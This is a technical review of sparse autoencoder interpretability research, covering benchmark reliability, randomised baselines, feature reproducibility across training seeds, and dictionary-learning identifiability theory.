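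Eight months after the first paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, and extracted millions of features. In a post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted a feature for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise. Such examples persuaded many researchers that SAEs could work on large models. But with millions of features, some would look impressive even if most did not, and no one can read them all.

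### Scoring a description

Researchers therefore have language models do the reading. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use a typical procedure:

1. Choose 200 latents at random, leaving out those that are almost never active.
2. For each latent, show a language model up to 15 passages that activate it most strongly, and ask for a short description, such as "math expressions".
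3. Give the description to a second copy of the model, along with 50 other passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Ask it to predict which passages activate the latent. The score is the share it gets right, so guessing scores 0.5.

Other versions of the test differ in what the second model predicts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the model is shown a passage with some words marked and predicts whether those words activate the latent. In an older version, the model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each word, which is more informative but takes more computation.

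A high score means that the description predicts when the latent is active, but the description may still be too broad. If a latent responds only to the word "plaintiff", the description "legal language" will probably score well, because few random passages are about law. The score also doesn't depend on what the network does with the latent, so a latent that responds to every comma could get a perfect score without explaining anything of interest.

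### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested what high scores prove by training SAEs in which part of the SAE could not learn. If the scores detect meaningful features, these handicapped versions should do much worse than ordinary SAEs. They compared three:

- In the frozen decoder version, the decoder vectors are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder vectors are random and stay fixed. The SAE can still learn its decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.
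- In the soft-frozen decoder version, each decoder vector starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The SAEs with random parts scored 0.87 for readability, and the ordinary ones 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues also used two tests that don't involve descriptions. Sparse probing finds the single latent that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how accurately that latent classifies new texts. The SAEs with random parts scored 0.69, and the ordinary ones 0.72. Causal editing tests whether changing the latents for "Paris" makes the model place the city in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language its people speak. The SAEs with random parts scored 0.73, and the ordinary ones 0.72.

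No single handicapped version did as well as these pairs of numbers suggest, because the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active on average, look less even. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, from 0 for predicting the average activation every time to 1 for a perfect copy.

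| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

None of the three consistently matches the fully trained SAE. The frozen encoder also does poorly on readability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. In 30 comparisons across two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at one-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs of each kind, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

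Calling the soft-frozen version "random" also understates how much it can learn. The similarity limit of 0.8 lets each decoder vector turn by up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a typical random vector has a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value to any given feature, and turning 37 degrees towards the feature would raise that to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues are right that such a vector has practically no chance of matching the feature exactly, but it can get much closer than a random one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity to the feature of only about 0.3, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, still not far below the fully trained SAE.

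The experiment is stronger evidence against the benchmarks than against SAEs. A classifier can choose from tens of thousands of latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some will track sentiment by chance. They call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They also found on artificial data that SAEs can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features, so good reconstruction is not enough to show that an SAE has found those features either.

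### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. The randomised models had learned nothing about language, yet SAEs trained as usual on their activations often had readability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the original models, especially at the larger sizes.

In a control experiment, a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word, so the same word produced a different input every time it appeared. Readability scores fell almost to chance. The scoring model therefore can't interpret just anything, and the high scores for random networks must reflect some real regularity.

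That regularity probably comes from the text. Suppose the activations entering a layer are sums of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is sparse. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$, random or not, gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not $z$, so the same few features are active. A random layer therefore passes on the sparse structure in its input, and an SAE may find it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations sparser, but leave open which effect matters more. Either way, the SAE might be describing a random network correctly, since much of what such a network does is pass on information about the current word.

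Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the two kinds of network when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while latents in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. A readability score does not measure this difference. A latent for the word "Tuesday" and a latent for broken promises can both score 0.95, though only the second would suggest that the network had learned something difficult.

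The paper does not claim that SAEs find only what a random network would provide. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought they were partly due to the particular scoring procedure.

### What a tie in the scores means

If two SAEs get the same score, they may be equally good, or the test may be too crude to tell them apart. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. He first scored one SAE five times, changing only the random choices in the scoring, such as which latents to describe.

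Chanin calculated from the five scores that two single scores must differ by 3.93 times the standard deviation for the difference to be reliable. For readability, the standard deviation was 0.004, so the scores must differ by about 0.016. One-latent probing was noisier, so its scores must differ by 0.035. By this measure, the readability gap of 0.03 between ordinary SAEs and those with random parts is probably real, but a probing gap of the same size could come from scoring noise alone. The comparison is rough because Chanin used a different SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues averaged their probing scores over three runs.

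Two of the benchmarks had worse problems than noise. One tests whether deleting some latents removes a misleading association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession. The other tests whether deleting the latents for one class impairs detection of that class alone. At some settings, scores on both fell as SAEs trained longer. Chanin also built artificial activations from known features and included an ideal SAE built from those features. On the first benchmark, the ideal SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones.

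Sparse probing did better, since its scores were generally higher for SAEs that had recovered the known features better. But when the classifier could use 16 latents to detect a single feature, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check readability scores this way, because artificial activations have no text to describe.

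The main reply to the experiments with random parts is that failing to separate a trained SAE from a handicapped one on a weak test doesn't show that the trained SAE's latents are meaningless. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that latents that reappear under new seeds have higher readability scores than those that don't, so the scores carry some information.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match corresponding items in formal mathematics, in knowledge graphs and across languages. It compared a trained SAE with a random encoder that had the same number of latents and the same sparsity. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. In mathematics, it led by 0.10 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means the correct match always comes first. The random latents did worse than the model's ordinary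 activations on every task.

Training clearly helps here, but the random encoder was a weaker baseline than the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, in which some parts were still trained. Latents could also be useful for matching without being the units that the language model uses.

### Plain neurons as an alternative

One argument for SAEs is that a behaviour seems to involve too many neurons to follow, so a sparser set of units would help. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B by looking at how it makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is".

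They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the top ones as the circuit and replaced the rest with their average values. If $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verbs, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only})-m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{everything ablated})}.$$

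A value of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole preference. They also ablated only the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, and SAE latents did not give smaller circuits.

Earlier work had found neurons much less sparse, partly because it measured the output of each block of neurons, after the network had mixed them together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made circuits about a hundred times smaller. Arora and colleagues also estimated influence with a better method, which closed the remaining gap.

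The comparison of neurons with latents was based on the number of units and did not score how readable each one was, so 200 neurons with several meanings each could still be harder to understand than 200 latents. Some neurons do seem to be readable, at least in groups. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that handled separate steps, such as going from the city to the state, and could change the answer by altering those neurons.

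Using neurons also avoids two problems with SAEs. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so an explanation in terms of latents leaves out whatever the reconstruction missed. The latents also depend partly on the seed used to train the SAE, whereas neurons are part of the network and so are the same for every researcher who studies it.

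## How much the features change when a sparse autoencoder is trained again

To measure how much an SAE's latents depend on the seed, researchers train it several times on the same network and the same texts, usually in the same order, and change only the random starting weights. They then look for each latent of one run among the latents of another. The published share of latents found again ranges from about 1% to more than 90%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the SAEs, and some comes from how researchers count matches.

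### Comparing two dictionaries

Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, researchers match them by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. Suppose two runs of a tiny SAE produce three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The simplest method gives each latent in the first run its nearest match in the second. A1 and A2 then both get B1, and B2 goes unused. One-to-one matching instead uses each latent only once. Three latents allow six such pairings, and the highest total, 0.95 + 0.55 + 0.65 = 2.15, comes from pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Real dictionaries allow far too many pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without doing so. Song and colleagues needed a few hours to match dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

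Most studies count a latent as found again if its similarity to its match is at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 46 degrees or less. In the example, only one of the three pairs passes, even though their mean similarity is 0.72. Two other runs might have matches of 0.75, 0.72 and 0.71. Their mean would be almost the same, at 0.73, but all three pairs would pass. A cutoff doesn't distinguish 0.69 from 0.10, and a mean doesn't show whether every latent moved a little or a few moved a lot.

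Using nearest matches would have raised both numbers in the example, to two latents out of three and a mean of 0.80. The choice of method makes less difference on real SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

Paulo and Belrose use a strict version of the cutoff. They match the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same partner and both similarities exceed 0.7. Song and colleagues prefer a mean, which they call PW-MCC, short for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. For two dictionaries of $F$ latents with decoder vectors $d_i$ and $d'_j$, it is

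$$\frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\lvert\cos(d_i,d'_{\pi(i)})\rvert,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one matchings. The absolute value means that a flipped sign doesn't count as a difference. With more than two runs, they average over the pairs of runs.

Both of these numbers describe a whole dictionary. To measure each latent separately, Gerasimov and colleagues train many SAEs and calculate the latent's reappearance probability, which is the share of the other runs that contain a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

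Chance alone produces some similarity, because each latent is matched with the most similar of thousands. With 768 dimensions, as the activations have in several experiments below, a random direction has an average similarity of about 0.14 to the nearest of 16,384 other random directions. With 128 dimensions and 512 directions to choose from, the average is about 0.27. A mean similarity of 0.3 would therefore be clear evidence of agreement in the first case but almost no evidence in the second.

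*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports every score against a random baseline of this kind. In experiments with limited computing power, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between decoder vectors from different runs was still within 1.5% of the baseline. Longer training made these vectors more similar, but agreement between the latents' activations increased more slowly. Stopping training when the reconstruction looks good could therefore produce latents that hardly any other run would reproduce.

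### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one block of neurons in Pythia-160M. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. On Pythia, the similarities between paired latents formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of largely dissimilar pairs.

With nine runs in all, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would still be unmatched after eight more runs. So the chances must be very unequal, with some latents returning nearly every time and others almost never. The curve that best fitted the decline in unmatched latents levelled off above zero, which suggests that some would stay unmatched however many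 runs one added.

Many of the unmatched latents are readable. Paulo and Belrose scored descriptions of every latent in two runs. Latents shared by more runs had higher scores on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these responds to definite articles and other common words in formal legal language, and its description scored 0.91. Its closest partner in the other run, at a similarity of 0.27, responds to punctuation and short connecting words. By comparison, a pair at 0.75, just above the cutoff, consists of two latents for the percent sign. Paulo and Belrose chose the first pair to show a readable latent with a poor match, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a researcher who reads only one SAE can miss readable latents that appear when training with another seed.

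Song and colleagues found more consistent features for the same language model. Their TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80, against roughly 0.14 for random directions. These SAEs had half as many latents and were trained on a different set of activations, and Song and colleagues chose each SAE's settings to maximize PW-MCC.

The choice of measure explains part of the gap between 42% and 0.80, since the mean can be 0.80 even when many latents are below 0.7. But Paulo and Belrose's runs also agreed less. In their SAEs, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents on which the two matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the average over all latents must have been below 0.72.

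Song and colleagues also checked whether similar directions have similar meanings. They had a language model describe matched latents from two runs, each without reference to its partner, and had a language model rate how alike the two descriptions were, from 1 to 10. Pairs whose decoder vectors had a similarity below about 0.11 averaged 1.7, and pairs above 0.58, which made up about 83% of all pairs, averaged 8.3. These ratings support using decoder vectors as a stand-in for meaning. They give little guidance on where to set a cutoff, because only 20 pairs were rated in each group and the top group mixes near-identical directions with pairs more than 50 degrees apart.

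The most detailed picture comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained the same TopK SAE 96 times on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. As in the Pythia experiment, the average hides two groups. About 52% of the latents came back in at least 95% of the other runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. About 10% came back in at most 5% of runs, and they call these unstable. (Another table in the same paper gives 45% and 8% for what seems to be the same setting.)

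They then trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still got high readability scores. Heap and colleagues had shown that readability scores often don't distinguish a trained network from a random one. At least in this comparison, the share of latents that reappeared when the SAE was retrained did distinguish them.

### Stable and unstable latents

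Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of words and word fragments compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Typical unstable latents respond to 'the substring "Tro" at the start of words' or to words ending in "-el", while typical stable ones respond to the phrase "no longer" or to reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32% respectively. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 a hundred labelled descriptions without telling it what the labels meant, and it then classified a hundred new ones with 88% accuracy.

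Unstable latents also have little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents to zero, removing either stable ones or four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable ones' lower activity. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the quality of the reconstruction, and it made little difference to GPT-2's next-word predictions when the network ran on the reconstruction instead of its own activation. Removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage.

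This makes the instability less worrying for someone who wants an overall account of what a network does. It is less reassuring for someone searching for a rare behaviour, because the measurements are averages over ordinary text and would hardly be affected by a latent that matters a great deal on one input in a hundred thousand.

Song and colleagues found a similar link with frequency when they divided matched latents by how often they are active:

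| Active per million words or fragments | Number of latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Individual latents vary widely around these averages. In the second group the standard deviation is 0.30, so it must contain many latents with excellent matches and many with very poor ones. Paulo and Belrose found that the most active latents had counterparts in all eight other runs and the least active had none. Between these extremes, however, a significant number of unmatched latents were active more often than latents found in every run, so how often a latent is active doesn't tell you much about whether it would appear again in another run.

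### Predicting stability from one run

Training an SAE dozens of times to find out which latents are stable takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the stable latents from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. A latent counted as stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other runs, and as unstable if it had no such match in either. They then fitted a classifier to six statistics that take little compute to calculate, such as how often the latent is active, how strongly it activates, and how much worse the reconstruction gets without it.

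The classifier was judged by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. Frequency alone gave 0.61, and all six statistics together gave 0.87.

The best single predictor of a latent's stability was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between its decoder vector and the ten nearest in the same dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.82. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to be stable. This surprised Lim and colleagues, who had expected every run to find the same isolated directions, and crowded regions to leave more room for runs to differ.

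This result could be an artifact, because a latent in a crowded region could easily pass the cutoff by landing near the wrong partner. To test this, Lim and colleagues compared when the latents were active. Across the same texts, the activations of stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their best matches, but at most 0.03 with those of their second-best matches. The best matches were therefore responding to the same words. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. Lim and colleagues also rotated the other run's dictionary at random, which keeps its crowded and empty regions but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the best matches no better than chance.

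The classifier also works on networks it was not fitted to, though the statistics it uses may first need rescaling. When Lim and colleagues applied it to the larger Pythia-410M, it scored 0.82. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, because one of the statistics varies 142 times as much there as in Pythia-70M and outweighed the others. Rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's range raised the score to 0.77.

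Fitting the classifier still requires training several SAEs once. The scores also come from an easier task than the one a user would face, because Lim and colleagues left out latents that had a match in only one of the other two runs and latents that were almost never active.

### Sparsity, size and length of training

In the same experiments, consistency depended strongly on $k$, the number of active latents. The share of latents that were stable was 64% with $k$ set to 64, 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. With $k$ at 256, 69% of the latents never became active, and only about 16% of the others were stable. This setting is extreme for a network whose activations have just 512 entries, because a description that uses half that many latents for every input is hardly sparse.

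Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap falls as $k$ rises, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, whose stable share fell from 62% at a $k$ of 32 to 50% at a $k$ of 80. However, Song and colleagues report that consistency suffers when $k$ is too low as well as when it is too high, because an SAE with too few active latents also represents concepts inconsistently.

Dictionary size has no such regular effect. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries with more latents overlapped less between training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues tried three sizes on several networks and got mixed results. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

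Longer training makes more latents stable, up to a point. In Lim and colleagues' runs with a $k$ of 64, 15% of the latents they could classify were stable after 50 million tokens (words or word fragments) and 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to ten billion tokens and found that the unstable share fell quickly at first, then levelled off at about 8%, so even longer training would probably leave some latents unstable.

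The lowest reported figures may be mainly due to too little training. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained TopK SAEs on three language models, both in their original form and with up to 60% of their weights set to zero. They counted two latents as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbor and their similarity was at least 0.7. Between 1.1% and 3.9% of latents matched across SAEs trained with different seeds.

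The figure for the unpruned Gemma 3 was also low, at 2.7%, so pruning isn't the cause. Borobia and colleagues say such low rates are to be expected from large TopK dictionaries, because an activation has many equivalent sparse descriptions. But Gerasimov and colleagues studied one of the same models, Gemma-2-2B, at the same layer and with a dictionary of similar size, and found that 56% of the latents reappeared in nearly every run. They trained their SAEs on about a billion tokens, while Borobia and colleagues repeatedly used the activations from 1.5 million. Their stricter rule for a match will have lowered their figure somewhat, but it is very unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

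Another result from Borobia and colleagues suggests that the latents may not have moved far from their random starting points. When they compared SAEs trained on an original network and on a lightly pruned copy, they found matches for 50% to 80% of the latents, far more than between two SAEs trained on the same network. They take the difference as evidence that they are measuring real effects of pruning. However, they used the first seed as the reference for these comparisons, and if both SAEs started from the same random weights, the shared start could account for much of the agreement. It would also explain why the rarest latents matched best, the reverse of what Song and colleagues found between seeds. Training adjusts a rarely active latent less often, so it stays closer to where it began.

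Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's models. Its developers told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Studies that match latents between these SAEs may therefore find more agreement than they would with independent runs.

### Does TopK or L1 agree more between runs?

Researchers disagree about whether SAEs that use TopK or SAEs that use an L1 penalty are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with L1, even after allowing for differences in sparsity. They also cite earlier studies in which L1 SAEs shared more than 90% of their latents, though those SAEs were smaller. Gerasimov and colleagues agree with them. On one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in every SAE, they got these results:

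| | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

With about the same number of active latents, L1 is much more consistent than TopK but reconstructs the activations less well. At equal reconstruction quality (second and third rows), L1 is still more consistent, at 76% compared with 62%, but it needs nearly three times as many active latents.

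Song and colleagues compared seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M. TopK and BatchTopK had the most consistent features across training runs, as measured by PW-MCC, and the ordinary L1 version scored lower.

The two sides use different measures, one the share of latents above a similarity cutoff and the other the mean similarity, but this probably doesn't explain their disagreement. The mean equals the area under the curve that shows what share of latents passes each possible cutoff. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cutoff, L1 stayed ahead of TopK throughout, so it would very probably have had the higher mean as well.

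Dictionary size cannot explain the difference either, because both studies used 16,384 latents. But it may help explain why Paulo and Belrose's large TopK SAEs did so much worse than the small L1 SAEs in earlier work.

The two studies handle sparsity differently. Gerasimov and colleagues report results at similar numbers of active latents, while Song and colleagues chose the most consistent settings they could find for each type of autoencoder, which may have quite different numbers of active latents. But they chose the settings for L1 and TopK in the same way, so the procedure doesn't obviously favour either.

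A more likely explanation is that Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 SAEs trained better than Song and colleagues'. Song and colleagues found that theirs had many latents that were hardly ever active and hardly ever matched, which lowered the mean. Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 SAEs can't have had many such latents, since only 0.3% to 0.6% were unstable. These SAEs were trained on about twice as much text, and their training setup includes an extra term that brings inactive latents back into use.

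But more training may not always help L1. On artificial data with 16 known features, Song and colleagues found that the L1 version's average similarity to the true features peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63 with further training, while TopK's rose to 0.97.

The comparisons also used different networks. The two that favour L1 used GPT-2, and Song and colleagues' main one used Pythia-160M. Until someone trains both kinds of SAE on both networks for the same length of time, there's no good basis for saying either is more consistent in general.

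### When the conclusion doesn't depend on the latents

A conclusion drawn from an SAE could hold across training runs even if the latents change. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make such a claim in *PHYSSAE* about physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation such as the one describing how heat spreads. They trained 18 of these networks on six equations, then trained three L1 SAEs, each with 512 latents, on every network.

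The SAEs had few latents in common. After one-to-one matching, their average similarity was between 0.33 and 0.37, while random directions would have scored about 0.26. Only 1% to 2% of latents had a match above 0.7, so an L1 penalty doesn't guarantee consistency. These SAEs were not very sparse, with 15% to 28% of their latents active on a typical input.

Patil and colleagues then looked for latents that track physical quantities, such as how steeply the temperature changes from place to place. For each quantity, they picked the latent whose activation followed it most closely, subtracted that latent's contribution from the network's activation, and recorded where the solution changed. For the heat equation, 80% of the change fell within about 17% of the region of space and time that the network covers. When they instead removed a principal component, which is a direction found by a standard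 method that doesn't use sparsity, the same share of the change covered 70% of the region.

Patil and colleagues report that the size of the affected region stayed stable across seeds for four of the six equations, even though the latents did not. However, that comparison varied the seed of the physics network. The procedure they describe uses latents from the first of the three SAEs, and they don't report repeating the interventions with the other two. Their evidence suggests that retraining the physics network leaves the result much the same, but it doesn't show whether retraining the SAE with a new seed would do so too.

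Their comparison with other latents also complicates the claim. For each chosen latent, they removed ten others that were about equally active but did not track the quantity. By the paper's definition, a negative score means that the chosen latent had the more concentrated effect. The average score is negative for only two of the six equations, although parts of the text treat a positive score as success. If the definition is right, removing almost any of these latents changes a fairly small region, whichever physical quantity it tracks. That result could easily recur with a different seed, because it would hardly depend on finding the same latents.

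## Why repeated trainings find different features

Two training runs may find different features because training missed the single best dictionary, or because many dictionaries describe the activations equally well. A better training method should make the features more similar in the first case, but it won't help in the second, where the seed determines which of the equally good dictionaries a run finds.

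A problem is identifiable when the data and the objective determine the solution uniquely, apart from order, scale and sign. Theorists have proved that sparse dictionaries can be identifiable, even with more features than dimensions. Real SAEs depart from the conditions of those proofs in several ways.

### When there is only one answer

Suppose each activation vector $x$ is a sum of a few features, so that $x = Dz$. The $F$ columns of $D$ are the feature directions. The code $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries, which give the amount of each feature present.

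Some dictionaries allow two codes for the same activation. If four of the directions satisfy $d_1 + d_2 = d_3 + d_4$, an activation equal to that sum could contain features 1 and 2 or features 3 and 4, and nobody could tell which. The spark condition rules this out. It requires that, for any two codes $z$ and $z'$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries each,

$$Dz = Dz' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z'.$$

In other words, among any $2k$ of the directions, none is a mixture of the others. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, point out that almost every dictionary satisfies this condition if the activations have at least $2k$ dimensions. With $k = 64$ active latents, that means 128 dimensions, and GPT-2's activations have 768. So superposition doesn't by itself prevent a unique answer.

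Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition also makes the dictionary unique, given suitable examples. There is a set of

$$N = k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

codes with the following property. Suppose $D$ satisfies the spark condition, and a rival dictionary of the same size can reconstruct every activation $Dz$ exactly with at most $k$ active latents. Then the rival contains the same directions as $D$, apart from order, scale and sign. Two SAEs that both reconstruct these activations perfectly must have learned the same features.

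The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with $k = 2$, where two features are present at a time. If the features are "royal", "female" and "plural", activations that contain "royal" and "female" all lie in one plane, and those that contain "royal" and "plural" lie in another. The planes cross in a single line, which is the "royal" direction. A rival dictionary has a finite number of pairs of latents, so with enough different examples from the royal–female plane, two of them must use the same pair. That pair must then lie in the plane. The same is true of every other plane, and the rival dictionary can only have a pair in each plane if its latents lie where the planes cross. If "royal" only appeared with "female", the data would not determine its direction within their shared plane.

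The theorem requires $k\binom{F}{k}$ examples of each possible combination of $k$ features. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the total number of examples, $N$, is about $10^{363}$, whereas the longest training run in the last section used $10^{10}$ activations.

However, this number is sufficient but not necessary. Hillar and Sommer show that if the amounts of each feature are random, only $k+1$ examples of each combination are enough, or about $10^{182}$ in all. They leave open how much further the number can fall. Garfinkle and Hillar showed that most combinations can be missing. For example, if 16 features are arranged in a four-by-four grid and four are active at a time, the eight combinations formed by the rows and columns are enough, because each feature is the only one that its row and column share. Their theorem then requires 43,688 examples, compared with 13 million for the original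 theorem.

The requirements fall much further when there are only as many features as dimensions. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites proofs that roughly $r \log r$ examples can be enough for $r$ features, as long as no more than about $\sqrt{r}$ are active at once. For 768 features, that is around 5,000 examples, give or take a constant factor. Nobody has shown that so few examples are enough for dictionaries as large as those of SAEs, but experiments on small ones are encouraging. Song and colleagues tested a TopK SAE on data with 16 known features, three of them active at a time. The original theorem would require 940,800 examples, but the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000.

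Real SAEs also never reconstruct activations perfectly. Garfinkle and Hillar allow for this by proving that, if the errors are small enough, the learned directions are off by at most a fixed multiple of the error. It isn't clear that SAE errors are small enough, since the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 left about a tenth of the variance unexplained. It is also impossible to check from the activations alone whether they include the combinations of features that the theorem requires. Song and colleagues, who apply the theorem to TopK SAEs, therefore treat high agreement on a real network as an empirical finding rather than something the theorem guarantees.

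### How training can miss the answer

The theorem applies only to dictionaries that already reconstruct the data, and Hillar and Sommer leave open whether training will find one. Unlike the lasso's loss, the loss of an SAE can have many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though better ones exist.

Suppose three perpendicular features, A, B and C, are equally common and appear one at a time, and an SAE with three latents can use only one latent per activation. Training can leave two latents pointing at A and the third halfway between B and C. Turning the third latent towards B reduces the error on B exactly as much as it increases the error on C. The two latents at A have a score of zero on B and C, so they are never active there and training doesn't pull them towards either. The SAE is stuck, although one latent per feature would give no error. With another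 seed, two latents might have ended up at B instead.

Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra term to revive inactive latents. This should free some SAEs from traps like this one, but it didn't remove the instability on GPT-2.

An SAE can also have a good dictionary but encode inputs poorly, because its encoder computes each code in a single pass instead of searching for the best one. The resulting loss of quality is called the amortisation gap.

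Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on artificial 768-dimensional activations built from 4,096 features. For one type of SAE, the dictionaries from different runs had an average similarity of 0.94. But when they used the encoders to select latents, the overlap between two runs was only 0.49, meaning that about half of the latents active in either run were active in both. They then selected latents from the same dictionaries with a slower method, adding one at a time to explain what the previous ones had left over. The overlap rose to 0.91, so most of the disagreement came from the encoders.

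A poor encoder may also affect the dictionary, because training fits the decoder to the codes the encoder produces. In the three-colour example, a simple encoder gave red and green half their true strength. Although the true directions are best for ideal codes, others may work better with codes like these.

Conversely, a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues proved that some dictionaries allow a second encoder that reconstructs just as accurately as the first but activates different latents on some inputs. Most of the studies in the last section compare decoder vectors, which would miss this disagreement.

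### Looking for features that are known to exist

With artificial data, the experimenter knows the true features, so we can tell whether training failed to find the right answer or no right answer existed. In the test with 16 features, Song and colleagues gave each SAE exactly 16 latents. TopK scored 0.97 and the L1 version ended at 0.63. The activations had only eight dimensions, and 16 random directions in that space would score about 0.6 on this measure, so the L1 version had learned almost nothing about the true features.

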